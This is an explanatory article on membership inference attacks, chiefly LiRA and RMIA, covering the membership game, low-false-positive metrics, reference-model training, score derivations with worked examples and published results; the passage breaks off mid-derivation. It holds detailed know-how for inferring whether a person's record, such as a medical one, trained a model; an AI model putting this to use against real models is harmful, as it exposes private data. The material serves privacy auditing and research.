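# Membership inference with reference models: how LiRA and RMIA work, and what they need to know about the target's training

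## Membership inference and what the attacker is assumed to know

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given data record was in the training set of a trained machine-learning model, called the target model. A record from that training set is a member, and any other record is a non-member. Training adjusts a model to do well on its training records, so the model often ends up more confident about them than about new records of the same kind. The attack relies on this difference, which can be tiny. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) ranks LiRA and RMIA as the strongest attacks that need only a model's outputs. Both train additional models to imitate the target, called reference models (or "shadow models" in many papers), and compare the target's output with theirs.

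### The membership game

Researchers state the problem as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In the version that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use, it runs like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some data distribution and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side the challenger picks a record at random from the training set; on the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same distribution, one that is not in the training set.
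3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker, together with its correct label.
4. The attacker may query the target model and may draw more records from the distribution, and then answers "member" or "non-member".
5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

Members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the attacker cannot win by spotting records that look unlike the training data. Because a fair coin decides membership, half of all challenge records are members, which is convenient for experiments but rarely true outside them. In practice, an attack returns a score, and the attacker answers "member" when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

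In an earlier version, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2018), the attacker also knows the size of the training set. The paper measures success as advantage, which is twice the probability of winning minus one. Advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and at or very near 1 for one who is never wrong.

### Why auditors play it, and whom a right answer can hurt

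A membership test needs no change to the training pipeline, and Carlini and colleagues give that as the reason it is by far the most common audit. Most other ways of measuring leakage interfere with training, for instance by planting strange records in the data to see whether the model memorises them. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the membership inference game is highly standardised, unlike reconstructing training data or inferring a person's missing attributes, and that formal reductions connect it to those stronger attacks. Yeom and colleagues proved one such link, showing that an attacker with an advantage at inferring attributes can use it to gain an advantage at inferring membership, but they did not prove the reverse.

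Revealing that someone was in a training set is often harmless. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* explains that membership may reveal nothing of note when the training set comes from the general public, but it reveals a lot when everyone in the set shares a disease. For example, everyone in the training set of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether a cancer immunotherapy will work has cancer, so membership reveals the diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested their attack on Texas hospital discharge records, which list diagnoses and procedures. The attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

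Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) report in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that the US standards institute NIST and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, both treat such attacks as a possible breach of confidentiality. They think the danger is overstated. If the training set is only a sample of a population, they argue, someone else with the same attributes known to the attacker may be the real member, so the targeted person can plausibly deny being in it. If the set covers the whole population, everyone already knows who is in it. This argument seems right where the attacker knows a few coarse attributes, such as age and postcode. It seems much weaker where the attacker holds a full and distinctive record and everyone in the training set shares one diagnosis, a case they also list as a possible violation of privacy. An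 audit therefore measures how much a model leaks about its records, but whether the leak matters depends on what those records are.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under that curve, the AUC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when half of the records are members. Yeom's advantage is TPR minus FPR.

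Carlini and colleagues object to balanced accuracy and AUC because both are averages. They imagine two attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05% (for attack A, 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50%), even though attack A exposes one user in a thousand with certainty and attack B is useless.

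The same thing happens with a real attack, Yeom and colleagues' LOSS attack, which uses only the target model's loss on the record. For a classifier, this loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The attack predicts "member" when the loss is low. Carlini and colleagues ran it on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. They trained the model on 25,000 images, kept another 25,000 as non-members, and took the usual precautions against overfitting. The model reached 92% accuracy on unseen images.

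The LOSS attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%, which suggests a moderate leak, but it could not reliably identify members. Its most confident "member" answers were for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and only 48% of them were right, slightly worse than chance. For the 1% with the highest loss, every "non-member" answer was right. The attack is therefore good at showing that a record was *not* in the training set, and its accuracy above chance comes entirely from images with high or intermediate loss. At an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

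For this reason, Carlini and colleagues report TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and most later work does the same. The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On CIFAR-10, an older attack by Long and colleagues has a balanced accuracy of only 53.5%, against 59.4% for LOSS. But at an FPR of 0.1%, it finds 2.2% of members, while LOSS finds none. TPR and FPR do not depend on how common members are, but the share of flagged records that are members does. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) shows that this share falls when members are rare.

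The two rates also connect the game to differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how far any one record can change the outcome of training. The guarantee has a strictness parameter ε (smaller is stricter) and a small allowance for failure δ. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, give the resulting ceiling, which at low FPR is

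TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack that flags 0.1% of non-members can flag more than about 0.27% of members. If an audit finds clearly more than that, the claimed guarantee does not hold.

Even TPR at a low FPR is usually an average over many records, so it can greatly understate the risk to a particular person. Jälkö and colleagues cite a result by Aerni and colleagues in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the TPR for individual records reached 99.9%.

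### Easy records and hard records

The LOSS attack fails on records the model predicts confidently, because low loss has two possible causes. The model may have trained on the record, or the record may be so typical that any decent model gets it right.

In an example with invented numbers, a plain photograph of a frog gets p = 0.99 from models that never saw it and p = 0.995 from models that did, so its loss falls from 0.010 to 0.005. A photograph of a frog half hidden behind a leaf gets p = 0.20 and p = 0.90 respectively, so its loss falls from 1.61 to 0.11. The hidden frog is much easier to attack because training on it changes the output much more. But a single threshold for all records cannot use this difference, because any threshold high enough to flag the hidden frog when it is a member (0.11) also flags the plain frog when it is not (0.010).

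Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and, for several images, plotted the losses of models trained with the image beside those of models trained without it. Some images had low loss either way, while others had very different losses in the two groups. How poorly models did on an unseen image was separate from how well they fit it when trained on it, so an outlier can still be easy to learn.

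Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived what the attacker should do about it. They assume that training is random in a particular way, with a set of parameters being exponentially less likely the higher its total loss on the training set. The best score for a record z is then

s(z) = (τ(z) − loss of the target model on z) / T,

where T describes how noisy the training is, and τ(z) is roughly the typical loss on z among models that have not seen it. If the target's loss equals τ(z), the attacker has learned nothing and should fall back on the share of members among the candidates. The further the loss lies below τ(z), the stronger the evidence of membership. Setting τ to the same value for every record gives back the LOSS attack, which is therefore the optimal test with the record's difficulty thrown away. And the natural way to estimate τ(z) is to train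 some models without z and look, which is what reference models are for.

In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that one can detect a person's presence in a mixed sample of many people's DNA. Shokri and colleagues applied membership inference to machine learning in 2016 and introduced reference models. They used the outputs of up to 100 of these models to train a second classifier, which learned what outputs on members look like in general. Yeom and colleagues showed in 2018 that the plain LOSS attack does almost as well without reference models, and tied its success to overfitting. Sablayrolles and colleagues gave every record its own threshold in 2019. In 2021, *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, by Watson, Guo and colleagues, simplified this to subtracting the average score of reference models trained without the record. When Carlini and colleagues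 re-ran all four attacks on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, Shokri's found 0.3% of members and Yeom's 0.0%, while the two that correct for difficulty found 1.7% (Sablayrolles) and 1.3% (Watson). The improvement would not have shown up in balanced accuracy, on which Sablayrolles's attack scored lowest of the four.

Watson and colleagues saw the same split in their experiments, most of which used a single reference model. For the loss score on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUC from 67.6% to 73.1% but lowered the accuracy from 71.2% to 65.7%. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) finds that subtraction also sharply raises the scores of some non-members whose loss was medium or large to begin with. An average also ignores spread, so a gap of 0.5 counts the same whether the reference models nearly agree on a record or vary widely. LiRA accounts for the spread by fitting a Gaussian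 to the reference models' outputs, and it remains the main benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

### What the attacker is assumed to know

A reference model is only useful if it behaves as the target would have if trained without the record (or with it). So the attacker has to copy the target's architecture, optimizer, hyperparameters such as learning rate and batch size, data augmentation (the random flips and shifts of training images), data distribution and training set size. For most of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker knows all this. Pradhan and colleagues point out that a model's creator can easily keep the hyperparameters private, and Golbari and colleagues add that attacks also tend to assume the attacker knows the member ratio, the share of candidate records that are members.

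Shokri and colleagues got around some of this for one kind of closed service. They attacked models built on Google's and Amazon's training platforms, which hid the architecture and the learning algorithm. They paid the same platforms to train their reference models. Against the Google model of shopping records, the attack reached 90% accuracy with reference models trained only on synthetic records, compared with 94% with real data. They found the synthetic records by searching for inputs that the target classified with high confidence. An attacker cannot train reference models this way when a service only answers queries and does not train models for its customers.

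Access to the weights is a separate advantage, but its value is less clear. Under the assumption of Sablayrolles and colleagues, the best attack depends on the target only through its loss, so the weights add nothing beyond the loss. But their result requires a good estimate of τ(z), which an outsider who cannot copy the training setup may not have. Golbari and colleagues designed their attack for that situation. It uses the weights and trains no reference models.

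The table compares what an attacker is usually assumed to know with what three kinds of tester can expect to know. The open-weight column covers models whose developers release the weights without the training code, and the last column covers services that only answer queries.

| | Usual assumption | Internal auditor | User of an open-weight model | User of a closed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
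| Architecture | Known | Knows it | Knows it, because running the weights requires it | Has to guess |
| Optimizer | Known | Knows it | Only if the developer published it | Has to guess |
| Learning rate and batch size | Known | Knows them | Only if the developer published them | Has to guess |
| Augmentation | Known | Knows it | Only if the developer published it | Has to guess |
| Data distribution | Attacker can draw fresh records from it | Holds the training data | Partly, if the developer names or describes the data | Has to guess from what the service does |
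| Member ratio | Known, usually one half | Sets it for the test, but has to guess what an outsider would face | Does not know it | Does not know it |

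## Computing the LiRA score

LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) tests whether the target model's output on a record looks more like the output of models trained with that record or without it. A reference model is an IN model for every record in its training set and an OUT model for all other records.

### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a pool of labelled records that includes the ones to test. Carlini and colleagues then proceed as follows:

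1. Draw N random subsets of the pool so that each record falls in exactly half of them.
2. Train one reference model on each subset, using the target's own training procedure.
3. Run every reference model on every record and note p, the probability it gives to the correct label. Convert p to the logit-scaled confidence φ = log(p/(1−p)).
4. For each record, compute the mean and variance of φ over its N/2 IN models, and again over its N/2 OUT models. Each pair of numbers defines a Gaussian (a bell curve).
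5. Query the target model on the record and compute its φ.
6. Divide the height of the IN Gaussian at that φ by the height of the OUT Gaussian. This ratio, Λ, is the score, and the attacker answers "member" when it exceeds a threshold.

Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, writes the score as a logarithm, which is easier to compute and to read:

log Λ = (φ − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²) + log(σ_out / σ_in).

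Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations from step 4. The first term grows as the target moves away from the typical OUT model. The second grows as the target moves away from the typical IN model, and it counts against membership. The third corrects for a difference in spread between the two groups.

Step 1 makes the attack practical. The basic algorithm handles one record at a time. The attacker draws a dataset, trains one model with the record added and one with it removed, and repeats. Training 128 IN models for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require 6.4 million models. With the subset design, 256 models give every image 128 IN and 128 OUT models. Carlini and colleagues took six minutes to train each model, so all 256 need about 26 hours of computing instead of about 73 years.

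A simple way to include each record in exactly half of the N models' training sets is to shuffle the list of models separately for each record and add the record to the training sets of the first N/2. Each training set then contains approximately half the pool.

The design also supplies targets for experiments. Brännvall trains one more model than the attack needs and treats it as the target, then repeats the attack with a different model as the target each time, for 32 runs in all. The experimenter knows every model's training set, so they can check every answer. Brännvall points out that the runs are not fully independent, because they share one collection of models.

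Training each reference model on half of the pool is only right if the target was also trained on half of it. Carlini and colleagues attacked public CIFAR-10 classifiers that someone else had trained on all 50,000 training images, so their reference models needed training sets of the same size. They drew 50,000 images for each reference model from the full 60,000, including the test images. Each image then had 213 IN models on average but only 43 OUT models. An auditor whose production model was trained on nearly all the available data will face the same shortage of OUT models.

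### A worked example

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on two photographs, an oddly posed dog and a typical truck. In both cases φ = log(0.98/0.02) = log 49, or about 3.89. The reference models (with invented numbers) behave differently on the two:

| | Odd dog | Typical truck |
|---|---|---|
| OUT models | mean 1.5, variance 1 | mean 4.5, variance 1 |
| IN models | mean 4, variance 1 | mean 5, variance 1 |
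| Target's φ | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | about 17 | about 0.65 |

For the dog, log Λ = (3.89 − 1.5)²/2 − (3.89 − 4)²/2 = 2.85, so the target's output is about e^2.85 ≈ 17 times as likely if the dog was in the training set than if it was not. For the truck, log Λ = (3.89 − 4.5)²/2 − (3.89 − 5)²/2 = −0.43, so the likelihood ratio is 0.65. Models trained without the truck are usually more confident than the target, so the output is mild evidence that the truck was not in the training set. The LOSS attack would give the two photographs identical scores, because the target's loss is 0.02 on both.

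The ratio also depends on how much the OUT models' outputs vary. If their standard deviation for the dog were 2 instead of 1, the ratio would drop from 17 to about 4, because models trained without the record would produce such a confident output more often.

When the OUT Gaussian is wider than the IN Gaussian, LiRA can score an example as a probable non-member even though the target is extremely confident on it. With the dog's wider OUT Gaussian and a target confidence of φ = 8 (p = 0.9997), the ratio is 0.13. The target's φ is far above both groups, but the wide OUT Gaussian has a higher density there than the narrow IN one. Nobody would conclude that the dog is a non-member by looking at the values, and the result comes purely from relying on the Gaussians far from the data.

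The spread generally helps. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) derives LiRA's ratio for Gaussian process regression, a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The spread term greatly raises the ratio for records on which non-member predictions are very uncertain. Even when that term vanishes, LiRA keeps an advantage over LOSS because it measures each record's own shift in the mean.

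### Why a likelihood ratio, and what one number leaves out

LiRA's score is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. This choice comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate than one that thresholds this ratio.

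In the membership game, the observation is the whole trained model. Carlini and colleagues write Q_in for the distribution of models that the training algorithm produces from random datasets containing the record, and Q_out for the distribution it produces from random datasets without it. The optimal score is the target model's density under Q_in divided by its density under Q_out. Nobody can compute this ratio, because both distributions are over all the weights of a neural network. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with its loss on the record (in practice φ, which carries the same information), so the attacker needs only two distributions of a single number.

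After this step, the lemma still guarantees that the ratio is the best test among those that use only φ, provided the attacker has the two distributions exactly right. Whether a test that used more information could do better depends on how training works. Sablayrolles and colleagues' theorem that the weights add no useful information beyond the loss assumes a particular distribution over trained weights. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that this assumption suits idealised training with shrinking steps and deliberately added noise, but not ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes finite steps. For SGD they derive an optimal score that also uses the model's gradients and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Computing this score requires access to the weights and knowledge of the learning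 rate, momentum and regularisation strength.

They turned the result into an attack and compared it with LiRA on networks small enough for the Hessian to be manageable. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, the attack found 7.52% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while LiRA found 0.98%. The differences were small on two image datasets: the attack found 0.89% to LiRA's 0.63% on pictures of clothing, and 0.51% to LiRA's 0.63% on handwritten digits.

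The comparison is uneven, though, because the new attack assumes the attacker knows every other record in the training set, and it does much worse without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to an attack that uses only the loss, with 100 reference models for each record. On a smaller version of the shopping data, this loss-only attack reached an AUC of 73.7%, against 79.1% for the attack that uses the weights. So the weights seem to contain some information about membership that the loss does not, at least in small networks. Carlini and colleagues tried a cruder use of the weights, adding the size of the gradient to LiRA, which raised the AUC but did not help at low FPR. An auditor should read a LiRA result as a lower bound on how much the model leaks.

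LiRA also does not use information about how the target divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare attackers who see different outputs and note that an attack is generally weaker when the attacker sees only the correct label's probability instead of every label's probability.

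### Why the reference models have to match the target

Q_in and Q_out are both distributions over models produced by the target's own training algorithm, so matching the training setup is part of the definition of the score. Zhu and colleagues also match the dataset sizes. If the target trained on n records, they train each OUT model on n fresh records and each IN model on n − 1 fresh records plus the one being tested.

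If the attacker trains the reference models differently from the target, LiRA still produces two Gaussians and a ratio, but the Gaussians no longer describe models like the target. Suppose the developer trained the target for longer than the attacker guessed, which raised every φ by 2. Models trained like the target would then average 3.5 on the dog without having seen it, while the attacker's OUT models still average 1.5. If the target never saw the dog and gives it a typical φ of 3.5, the attacker computes a ratio of about 6.5 in favour of membership. When Carlini and colleagues tested such mismatches, the wrong data augmentation weakened the attack more than the wrong architecture or optimizer.

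### Logit scaling and the Gaussian fit

A Gaussian covers the whole number line, but p lies between 0 and 1 and clusters near the ends, and the loss, −log(p), clusters near 0, so neither looks Gaussian. The logit, φ, spreads these clustered values out. As p goes from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999, φ rises in even steps from 4.6 to 6.9 to 9.2, while the loss goes from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001. Carlini and colleagues plotted all three quantities, and only φ was close to a pair of Gaussians. They also ran the attack with several other statistics in place of φ. All of them had an AUC between 68% and 72%, but their success at low FPR differed by orders of magnitude.

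One could skip the Gaussian and simply count how many OUT models are as confident as the target. With N models, such a count cannot distinguish false-positive rates below 1/N, which for 256 models is about 0.4%. Reaching 0.1% this way would take at least 1,000 models. A Gaussian lets the attacker extrapolate from a mean and a variance, and Carlini and colleagues report matching an earlier count-based attack with 400 times fewer models. (With few reference models even the variance is hard to estimate for each record, and a single variance shared by all records works better.)

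Fitting a Gaussian means assuming a shape for the tails, where the attacker has little or no data. Brännvall tested whether each record's values were Gaussian, using about 128 IN and 128 OUT values per record. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, about 6% of records failed a normality test that fails 5% of truly Gaussian data, so the fit is good. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, 74% of the IN distributions failed, with visibly heavy tails. Gaussian attacks still beat the alternatives when there were enough reference models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a similar result for its own Gaussian-based attack on CIFAR-10, which got gradually worse but did not collapse on the third of records with the least Gaussian outputs.

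Brännvall's explanation is that the target's output usually falls in the middle of the distribution, where the fit is accurate. In the cases an auditor cares about most, where LiRA confidently flags a member, this is true only of the IN Gaussian. The output is far out in the tail of the OUT Gaussian, like the dog's at 2.4 standard deviations. If the real OUT tail is heavier than a Gaussian's, the ratio overstates the evidence. The ranking of records may still hold, but this is a good reason not to take "17 times as likely" literally.

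### Computing the logit without rounding errors

The formula log(p) − log(1 − p) breaks down exactly where members tend to be, at p close to 1. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the computer cannot store any number between about 0.99999994 and 1. A model whose true confidence is 0.999999999 therefore reports p = 1, and 1 − p becomes zero. Carlini and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all the wrong labels:

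φ = log(p) − log(sum of the probabilities of the wrong labels).

The two formulas are mathematically the same, but a tiny probability that can be stored on its own is lost to rounding when it is subtracted from 1. Both formulas include a small constant inside the logarithm so that it never receives a zero. AI-SDC's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.likelihood_attack*, an open-source LiRA tool, defines a constant of 10^−16 to prevent numerical problems.

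The stable version needs the full list of probabilities, so an attacker who sees only the correct label's probability cannot use it. An attacker who can see the network's raw scores, before it turns them into probabilities, can more simply subtract the highest score among the wrong labels from the correct label's score. This difference works about as well as φ, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it where the scores are available.

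### Querying augmented copies

A model trained with data augmentation may also be unusually confident about flipped and shifted copies of a training image, so the attacker can query the model on those copies too. For m copies, Carlini and colleagues fit m-dimensional Gaussians with the same variance for every copy and no correlation between copies, then take the likelihood ratio as before.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each image had 162 possible copies, because it could be flipped or not and shifted by up to four pixels each way. The attack found 5.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1% when it queried only the original image. Adding the mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and using 18 copies raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 gave no improvement over 18.

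Treating the copies as uncorrelated makes the ratio much too extreme. A model that is confident about an image will usually be confident about its mirror image, but the formula counts the second output as independent evidence. If all 18 copies of the dog gave the same output, the ratio would be 17^18 instead of 17, although the attacker would have learned nothing after the first query. The scores still rank records well, and the results above depend only on that ranking.

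### The offline attack

The online attack, described so far, uses IN models, so the attacker has to know which records to test before training the reference models, and has to train new ones for each new batch of records. The offline attack uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance and reuse for any record outside their training sets. The AI-SDC tool runs the offline attack by default, with 100 reference models.

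Without IN models there is no ratio to take. The attacker asks instead how often a non-member would get an output as high as the target's:

tail probability = Pr[Z > φ], where Z follows the record's OUT Gaussian.

Carlini and colleagues use one minus this probability as the score, so a higher score still means "member". In the equivalent formulation in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the attacker answers "member" when the tail probability is below their target false-positive rate.

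For the dog, the target's φ is 2.39 standard deviations above the OUT mean, and the tail probability is about 0.8%. The attacker would flag it at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%. For the truck, the tail probability is about 73%, which is no evidence of membership. The strange result at φ = 8 does not occur with this test, because a higher φ always counts as stronger evidence.

The offline attacker cannot tell which records are worth testing. Suppose half the records in a batch behave like the dog and half like the truck. If the offline attacker allows a tail probability of 0.1% on every record, it finds about 28% of the dog-like members and 0.5% of the truck-like ones, or 14% overall. The online attacker has seen that training on a truck barely changes the output, so truck-like records almost never reach a high ratio. A single threshold on Λ can then flag 0.2% of the dog-like non-members as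 members while keeping the overall FPR at 0.1%, and it finds about 35% of the dog-like members, or 18% overall.

In the main experiments of Carlini and colleagues, working offline reduced the TPR by a similar amount. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% lower, in relative terms, than that of the online attack with the same number of reference models. The gap was wider on two tabular datasets in the appendix, where the offline TPR was 24.6% against 33.2% online for Texas hospital records, and 1.4% against 4.1% for shopping records. These datasets are closer to what many auditors will be testing. Brännvall ran both versions with 64 reference models on 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the average TPR at an FPR of 1% was 21.6% offline and 26.6% online. Replacing the missing IN Gaussian with a general one, pooled over many records, recovered part of the difference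 by raising the offline average to 24.6%.

### Main results

Carlini and colleagues ran the online attack with 256 reference models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. For WikiText-103, they trained a small GPT-2 language model. They trained each target on half the data and repeated each attack ten times. The table compares LiRA with the best earlier attack in each column.

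| | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Best earlier attack | LiRA, TPR at 0.001% FPR | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | 7.4% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| WikiText-103 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA's TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% means it correctly flags about 2,100 images and wrongly flags 25. Carlini and colleagues describe the attack as ten times more powerful than earlier ones at low FPR. On the two image datasets, the factor is closer to four at an FPR of 0.1% and more than ten at 0.001%. The second figure is much less reliable because an FPR of 0.001% on 25,000 non-members is a quarter of one image, so even ten repeats together contain only two or three false positives.

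The text result is weak by comparison, and LiRA barely improves on subtracting the average OUT loss.

Overfitting, measured as the gap between training and test accuracy, was a poor guide to these numbers. All the image classifiers had perfect accuracy on their training images. On new images, the CIFAR-10 model was right 90% of the time, and a model trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, was right 65% of the time. Yet the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack at low FPR. Among many CIFAR-10 models, Carlini and colleagues found pairs with identical accuracy gaps in which one model was 100 times more vulnerable than the other. More accurate models tended to be more vulnerable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss tracks LiRA's success closely, and suggests it as a warning sign that takes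 little compute. The two findings are compatible because loss also depends on the model's confidence, which can differ greatly between two images it classifies correctly.

### What each part of the attack contributes

LiRA combines several existing ideas, so Carlini and colleagues started from the LOSS attack and added them one at a time. The figures are TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| | CIFAR-10, online | CIFAR-10, offline | CIFAR-100, online | CIFAR-100, offline |
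|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + a threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| + logit scaling | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| + Gaussian likelihood | 5.6% | 4.7% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| + augmented copies | 8.4% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 22.3% |

The online attack sets each record's threshold at the midpoint between its average IN and OUT losses, as in the attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues. The offline attack uses the average OUT loss. LiRA's other components depend on these thresholds. Adding logit scaling and augmented copies to the LOSS attack without per-record thresholds gives a TPR of 0.1%, the same as guessing.

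Logit scaling alone barely changes the online attack's TPR on CIFAR-10 (1.7% to 1.9%) and sharply lowers it on CIFAR-100 (7.4% to 2.8%). Adding the Gaussian likelihood then brings the largest gain in both columns. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the two must be used together, since fitting Gaussians to unscaled losses often hurts as well. A likely reason is that the logit magnifies differences among very confident predictions. The scores of easy records then vary a lot from model to model, and some non-members land far above their thresholds by chance. The Gaussian removes this problem by dividing by each record's spread. This does not explain why scaling alone helps so much offline, where it nearly triples the TPR on CIFAR-100.

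On CIFAR-10, the augmented copies add the last 2.8 points, so the attack finds 50% more members than it does without them. They don't help when the developer trained without augmentation, as with the text and tabular models here.

### Which records are easiest to detect

The fitted Gaussians also show which records are exposed before anyone queries a target. Carlini and colleagues measure a record's exposure as the distance between its two means divided by the sum of its two standard deviations. The dog scores 2.5/2 = 1.25 and the truck 0.5/2 = 0.25.

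To see what makes this number large, they added 1,000 unusual images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained reference models on the result. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored close to 0. Images of the same classes from ImageNet, which look slightly different, scored somewhat higher. CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels scored higher still, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels scored highest of all. A model can learn a wrong label only by training on it, so a confident prediction of that label indicates that the record was in the training set.

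## Computing the RMIA score

RMIA (robust membership inference attack) measures how much more confident the target is about a record than the reference models are, then compares this gap with the gaps for other records from the same population. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) introduced it for auditors who have only a few reference models. In the paper's tests, RMIA beats LiRA by a wide margin with one to four reference models. Researchers disagree about which attack is stronger with hundreds of reference models.

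### The derivation

If x was not in the training set, some other record was there in its place. Zarifzadeh and colleagues therefore split the null hypothesis ("x is a non-member") into many possible worlds, one for each population record z that could have replaced x. For each z they define a pairwise likelihood ratio:

LR(x, z) = Pr(model | x) / Pr(model | z).

The numerator is the probability that training produces the target model when the training set contains x and its other records are random. The denominator is the same probability with z in place of x.

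Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, but Bayes' rule turns the question around:

Pr(model | x) = Pr(x | model) × Pr(model) / Pr(x).

The same holds for z, and Pr(model) cancels when one expression is divided by the other:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | model) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | model) / Pr(z)].

For a classifier, Zarifzadeh and colleagues take Pr(x | model) to be p, the probability the target gives to the correct label. Pr(x) is the average of p over all the models that training could have produced, not a measure of how common x is in the population. The attacker estimates this average with reference models. The first bracket is therefore the target's confidence in x divided by the average confidence in x, which this section calls the confidence ratio of x.

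The RMIA score is the share of population records that x beats by a factor of at least γ (gamma):

score(x) = share of z for which LR(x, z) ≥ γ.

The attacker answers "member" when the score reaches a threshold β (beta). In practice the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a set of population records that the target did not train on.
2. Run the target and the reference models on each of them and compute its confidence ratio. The attacker needs to do this only once.
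3. Compute the confidence ratio of the record under test.
4. Divide it by each population record's ratio and count how often the result is at least γ.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues use all the target's non-members except x as population records. An internal auditor can do the same, but an outsider does not know which records are non-members and has to find fresh ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the target gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 0.98, and the reference models give it 0.70 on average. The photograph's confidence ratio is 0.98/0.70 = 1.40. Suppose also there are only five population records, with ratios of 0.95, 1.02, 1.10, 1.30 and 1.45.

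With γ = 1, the photograph's ratio of 1.40 is higher than those of the first four population records, so its score is 4/5 = 0.8. With γ = 1.3, its ratio must be at least 1.3 times a population record's for that record to count. Only two of the five records have ratios of at most 1.40/1.3 ≈ 1.08, so the score is 0.4.

For an easier photograph, the target's confidence is also 0.98, but the reference models average 0.97, so the ratio is 1.01. At γ = 1, this exceeds only the first population record's ratio, so the photograph's score is 0.2.

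### Averaging over reference models

The online attack computes Pr(x) from equal numbers of IN and OUT models:

Pr(x) = ½ × (mean p of the IN models + mean p of the OUT models).

A random training set from a large population would almost never contain x, so an average over such sets would consist almost entirely of OUT models. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) offers a justification for weighting IN and OUT models equally instead. In its Bayesian version, the weight of the IN models is the probability that x is a member before observing the target. That probability is one half because the membership game decides membership with a fair coin.

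Including the IN models also limits the ratio. A target that trained on x should be about as confident as the average IN model, so its ratio can hardly exceed 2. Dividing by the OUT mean alone removes this limit. Suppose the OUT models give a very unusual record an average confidence of 0.02, and the target, which did not train on it either, gives it 0.10. The ratio would be 5, while a member with an OUT mean of 0.50 and a target confidence of 0.98 would get only 1.96.

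The offline attack has no IN models, so it estimates their mean from the OUT mean with a straight line:

IN mean ≈ a × OUT mean + (1 − a).

The line passes through 1 when the OUT mean is 1, because a record that every model already gets right with certainty has nothing to gain from training. The scaling parameter a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1, training on a record does not change the model's confidence in it at all, and at a = 0 it makes the model certain. Putting the estimate into the average gives

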